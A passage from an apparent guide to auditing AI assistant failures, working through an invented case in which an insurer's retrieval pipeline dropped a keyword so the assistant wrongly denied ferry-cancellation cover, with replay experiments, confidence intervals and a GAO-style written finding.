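In an exact replay, the restored run repeats the original token for token until the auditor changes something. In a statistical replay, individual runs vary, but their outcomes should follow the same distribution as in the original system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp require a measured rate of identical runs for an exact replay. For a statistical replay, they require auditors to repeat both the edited and unedited runs and to decide in advance how large a difference between restored and live runs to accept.

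A statistical replay is enough to claim that the missing amendment makes denials more likely, but an auditor who wants to claim that this particular run would have confirmed cover with the amendment present needs an exact replay with the same random numbers. Even then, adding the amendment changes the model's scores, and the two runs may soon have little in common. Shah notes that sharing random numbers between runs is hard once their texts diverge.

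Exact replay is most valuable for rare failures. Suppose the assistant denies cover in 2% of runs with the same input. Twenty statistical replays would have a 67% chance of producing no denials, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that something was missing from the snapshot. If the insurer runs its own model in deterministic mode and has saved the seed, it can reproduce the denial and examine it step by step.

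With a hosted model, the insurer can usually get only the statistical version. The auditor could then report how often the restored system denied cover with and without the amendment, and how closely the restored runs matched live ones.

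## A worked audit of one wrong answer

An audit of the ferry answer starts with the customer's complaint and ends with a written finding. In the version below, the insurer, its records, the dates, the scores and the replay results are invented.

On Tuesday 6 October 2026, an employee types, "Customer's ferry was cancelled. Can she claim?" The assistant cites clause 14 and replies that the policy does not cover cancelled ferries. An amendment replaced that clause in February, but the citation looks sound because the old text does exclude cancelled ferries. The customer complains on 15 October, and the insurer brings in an outside auditor.

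### Freezing the records

The auditor first asks the insurer to stop deleting anything connected with the request. The insurer rebuilds its search index every Sunday and deletes each snapshot after 14 days. The snapshot in use on 6 October dates from 4 October, so the auditor has three days left to save it.

Outside companies also delete their copies. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan reported in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation is needed. They also recommend logging changes to the model and the code around it, so that investigators can check whether a recent update caused the problem.

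For the ferry request, the auditor saves:

- the trace, with the full input and output of every model call
- the index snapshot, and the texts of clause 14 and the amendment as they stood on 6 October
- the versions and settings of the router, the search and all the models
- the insurer's change log for the previous month
- the policy database's own log of the lookup

The auditor then hashes the copies and leaves the hashes with a third party.

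### The timeline and its gaps

From the trace, the auditor builds this invented timeline, with times in milliseconds after the question arrived:

| Time | Step | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Routing | Score 0.41, threshold 0.50, so the small model drafts the reply |
| 40 | Query rewriting | "customer claim cancelled transport", without the word "ferry" |
| 400 | Search | 40 candidates, with clause 14 first and the amendment seventh; the system keeps five |
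| 450 | Policy lookup | The customer renewed on 3 March, after the amendment took effect |
| 900 | Drafting | Five passages in the input, without the amendment; the draft denies cover and cites clause 14 |
| 2,950 | Editing | A second model shortens the wording but keeps the conclusion and the citation |

The insurer wrote most of these records. *Requirements*, part of the auditing standards of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), treats evidence from a knowledgeable, unbiased third party as generally more reliable than evidence from the organisation under audit. The model provider still has its copy of the drafting request, which contains the same five passages. The provider has a stake in the result because a fault in the search would clear its model. But the insurer would benefit from the opposite result, and the two copies agree, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the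 amendment was not in the input.

The auditor also marks three gaps:

- The provider's response names the small model, but no independent record confirms which model ran.
- Nobody saved the random seeds, so the auditor can compare rates of wrong answers but can't reproduce the original run exactly.
- The trace does not include the rewriting model's reasoning, so the auditor can't tell why it dropped "ferry".

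When evidence has limits like these, GAO lets auditors look for corroboration, narrow the scope of the audit, describe the limits in the report or treat the limits themselves as a finding. Here the auditor describes the first two gaps and narrows the scope because of the third. The auditor will try to establish which step caused the wrong answer, but not why the rewriting model behaved as it did.

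### Rival explanations

Because the router chose the smaller, cheaper model, it is easy to blame that model for the wrong answer and overlook a missing word in the search query. When Naveed and colleagues gave coding agents the logs of ordinary runs, Claude Code found 21% of the faulty query rewrites and Codex found only 2%. Their own tool, which checks each stage separately, found 76%, but fewer than half of its warnings about rewrites were correct.

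The auditor therefore lists every plausible explanation before testing any of them, and names the record that could exclude each one.

| Explanation | Record that could exclude it | Evidence in the ferry case | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index lacked the amendment | Index snapshot | The amendment is there in full, so excluded | None needed |
| A permission filter removed it | Candidates left after the filter | It is among them, so excluded | None needed |
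| The database returned a wrong renewal date | The database's own log | The dates match, so excluded | None needed |
| The drafting model ignored the amendment | Assembled input | The model never received it, so excluded | None needed |
| The rewritten query pushed it down the ranking | Original and rewritten queries | "Ferry" is missing, so still possible | Restore the word |
| The cutoff removed it | Candidates below the cutoff | It ranked seventh and the system kept five, so still possible | Add the amendment to the input |
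| The small model was too weak | Router score and served model | The small model drafted the reply, so still possible | Give the large model the same passages |
| The editor made a correct draft wrong | Draft and final answer | The draft already denied cover, so excluded | Skip editing, as a check |
| The answer was a chance result | None | No single record can exclude this | Repeat the unchanged run |

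The auditor can rule out five explanations from the records before running any model. To decide what to test first, the auditor can compare the faulty trace with one from a known good run and find the first stage where they differ, as Chen and colleagues suggest in their study of configuration problems in retrieval systems.

On 5 October, the day before the error, another employee asked whether the policy covered a cancelled ferry and was answered correctly. The router sent that question to the small model too. The first important difference is that the rewritten query on 5 October kept the word "ferry", and the amendment ranked second in the results. This points to the rewriting step, but the employees worded their questions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the word.

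Rewriting models are known to drop words in this way. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) examined 60 failures on questions about courses, finance and medicine, and found in all three subjects rewritten queries that omitted a necessary keyword.

Restoring the word might not be enough, because a document that overrides another often uses different vocabulary. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a software flaw is still unpatched. The note announcing the fix ranked 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents, because it described a "release" rather than a vulnerability. A system that answered from the top few documents would wrongly report that the flaw was still open. The insurer's amendment could rank too low for the same reason, so the auditor has to run the search with the restored query.

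### Fifty replays per condition

The auditor restores the system from the saved records and first replays the request without changing anything. *ReplayRCA* requires every repeated action to return the same result, byte for byte, as the original run. In the ferry case, the recorded query returns the same 40 candidates in the same order, and the assembled input matches. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the quality of a restored run and the usefulness of a repair as separate questions. A match means the restored system can be used to test the explanations, but it isn't evidence for any of them.

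The unchanged condition repeats the recorded query through the same restored system as the other conditions. *ReplayRCA* calls this a paired placebo and measures a correction's effect as the difference between the corrected and placebo results, so any improvement that comes from restarting the run cancels out. The benchmark also discards failures that the placebo repairs more than 20% of the time, because an unstable failure makes a poor test. The ferry failure is stable enough to keep, because only 4 of the 50 unchanged replays (8%) avoid the wrong answer.

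The auditor counts a reply as wrong if it denies cover, following Shah's preference for fixed rules. The auditor also notes which clause each reply cites, because a rerun can fail for a different reason. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures of multi-agent systems. When they reran the tasks from the beginning, the same failure recurred in 67.97% of runs. These reruns seldom repaired a failure, so most of the remaining runs must have failed in a new way. Replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point raised the recurrence rate to 80.78%. In the ferry case, all 46 wrong answers in the unchanged condition cite clause 14, as the original did.

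These are the invented results:

| Condition | Wrong answers in 50 replays | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged run | 46 | 81% to 97% |
| Large model with the same passages | 44 | 76% to 94% |
| Amendment added to the small model's input | 4 | 3% to 19% |
| "Ferry" restored to the query | 5 | 4% to 21% |
| Editing skipped | 46 | 81% to 97% |

A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If $\hat p$ is the share of wrong answers and $n$ the number of replays, the interval is

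$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 46 wrong answers out of 50, this gives $0.890 \pm 0.078$, or 81% to 97%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable when a rate is close to 0 or 1. If all 50 answers were wrong, it would give a margin of error of zero.

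The auditor should print the formula as well as its name. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, used to call this formula the Agresti-Coull method, a name statisticians usually give to another, similar formula.

### Interpreting the results

Adding the amendment reduces wrong answers from 92% to 8%, and restoring "ferry" reduces them to 10%. Both intervals are far below that of the unchanged run. The small model can therefore answer the question correctly when it has the right text, and one missing word was enough to keep that text out.

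The auditor must also consider whether the extra text helped only by making the input longer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest controlling for this with inert text of the same length. In the ferry case, the restored query is a similar control. It moves the amendment up to second place, so the drafting model still receives five passages, and the improvement is almost as large.

With the large model, the rate falls by only four percentage points. The two intervals overlap, but two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so the auditor also calculates an interval for the difference, as Shah's software does. A standard method that combines the two Wilson intervals gives a range from 9 points worse to 17 points better. The large model may have helped a little, but the choice of model can't account for most of the failures. The auditor would need about 880 replays of each condition to have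 an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points.

This is probably because neither model had the amendment. The result doesn't show that the router chooses well in general, since the large model might do much better when the input contains the right passages but they are hard to interpret. Skipping the editor leaves the count at 46, but 50 replays are too few to rule out an effect of up to about 12 points in either direction.

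The auditor still has to choose whether to name the rewriting step or the cutoff as the cause. If the system had kept seven passages, the amendment would have reached the drafting model even without "ferry" in the query, so the failure needed both the missing word and a cutoff of five. The auditor names the rewriting step because it was supposed to preserve the meaning of the question, while a cutoff of five was enough for the intact query. Replays alone can't settle this choice, because it depends on a judgement about what each step should do. *ReplayRCA* acknowledges a similar limit, since a correction can repair a run without fixing the earliest cause.

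The auditor concludes that the rewriting step kept the amendment out of the drafting model's input. The choice of the small model was easier to notice but made little measurable difference.

### If one record had been missing

Without the rewritten query, the auditor would see only that the question contained "ferry" and that the amendment ranked seventh, which would look like a weak search. Running the rewriting model again might not reproduce the error, because the model might keep "ferry" this time. The auditor could still add the amendment to the saved input and show that its absence mattered, but couldn't tell whether the rewriting or the search was at fault.

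If the insurer had logged only the five passages it kept, the auditor could not have told whether a permission filter had removed the amendment or the search had ranked it low, for example 30th. The auditor might recover the ranking by rerunning the recorded query, but would need the old index, the old search settings and the employee's access rights on 6 October. Even then, the auditor would have to label seventh place in the finding as an inference from the rerun.

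Losing the old index would be more misleading. On 11 October, the insurer rebuilt the index with shorter passages, and the amendment now ranks third for the recorded query. An auditor using the new index would usually get the right answer with or without "ferry", and might dismiss the original error as bad luck. The saved list of candidates would still prove that the amendment had been in the old index, but the auditor couldn't test how the missing word affected the original search.

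### Writing the finding

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) doesn't bind a private insurer, but its form for a finding suits the ferry case. GAO's current edition applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. A finding can have four elements:

- *Criteria*, or what should have happened. The answer should have followed the amendment.
- *Condition*, or what did happen. The assistant denied cover.
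- *Cause*, or what explains the difference. The rewriting step dropped "ferry".
- *Effect*, or the consequence. The customer may have lost a valid claim.

Replays fit a second form, the impact finding, which *Audit Findings*, Graduate School USA's training guide for government auditors, describes. An impact finding estimates what would have happened without an intervention and compares that with what happened. In the ferry case, the interventions are the changes made in the replays, such as restoring the word and adding the amendment. The auditor uses the four-part form for the whole finding and the replay comparisons as evidence for the cause.

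The finding could read:

> On 6 October 2026, the assistant told a customer that a cancelled ferry was not covered, although an amendment in force that day covers it (recorded). The rewriting step dropped "ferry" from the search query, and the amendment ranked seventh when only the top five passages reached the model (recorded). In 50 replays per condition, restoring the word reduced wrong answers from 46 to 5, and adding the amendment to the passages reduced them to 4 (tested). The rewriting step therefore caused the wrong answer by keeping the amendment from the model (inferred). With the same passages, the large model gave 44 wrong answers, so the choice of model made little measurable difference (tested). Skipping the edit still gave 46 wrong answers (tested). The customer may have lost a valid claim (inferred).

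The statement about the cause is labeled "inferred" because the replays measured how often the restored system fails, while the finding is about one answer on one day. The inference is strong, given rates of 92% and 10%.

GAO notes that the cause can serve as a basis for recommendations. Switching off query rewriting altogether could harm other answers. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) tested rewriting on 648 questions about finance. Rewriting worsened the search results for 225 questions, improved them for 122 and hardly changed them for 301. The effect depended on whether the new words were closer to the documents' vocabulary or further from it. The insurer could instead search with both the employee's original question and the rewritten one, after testing the change on a sample of its own past questions.
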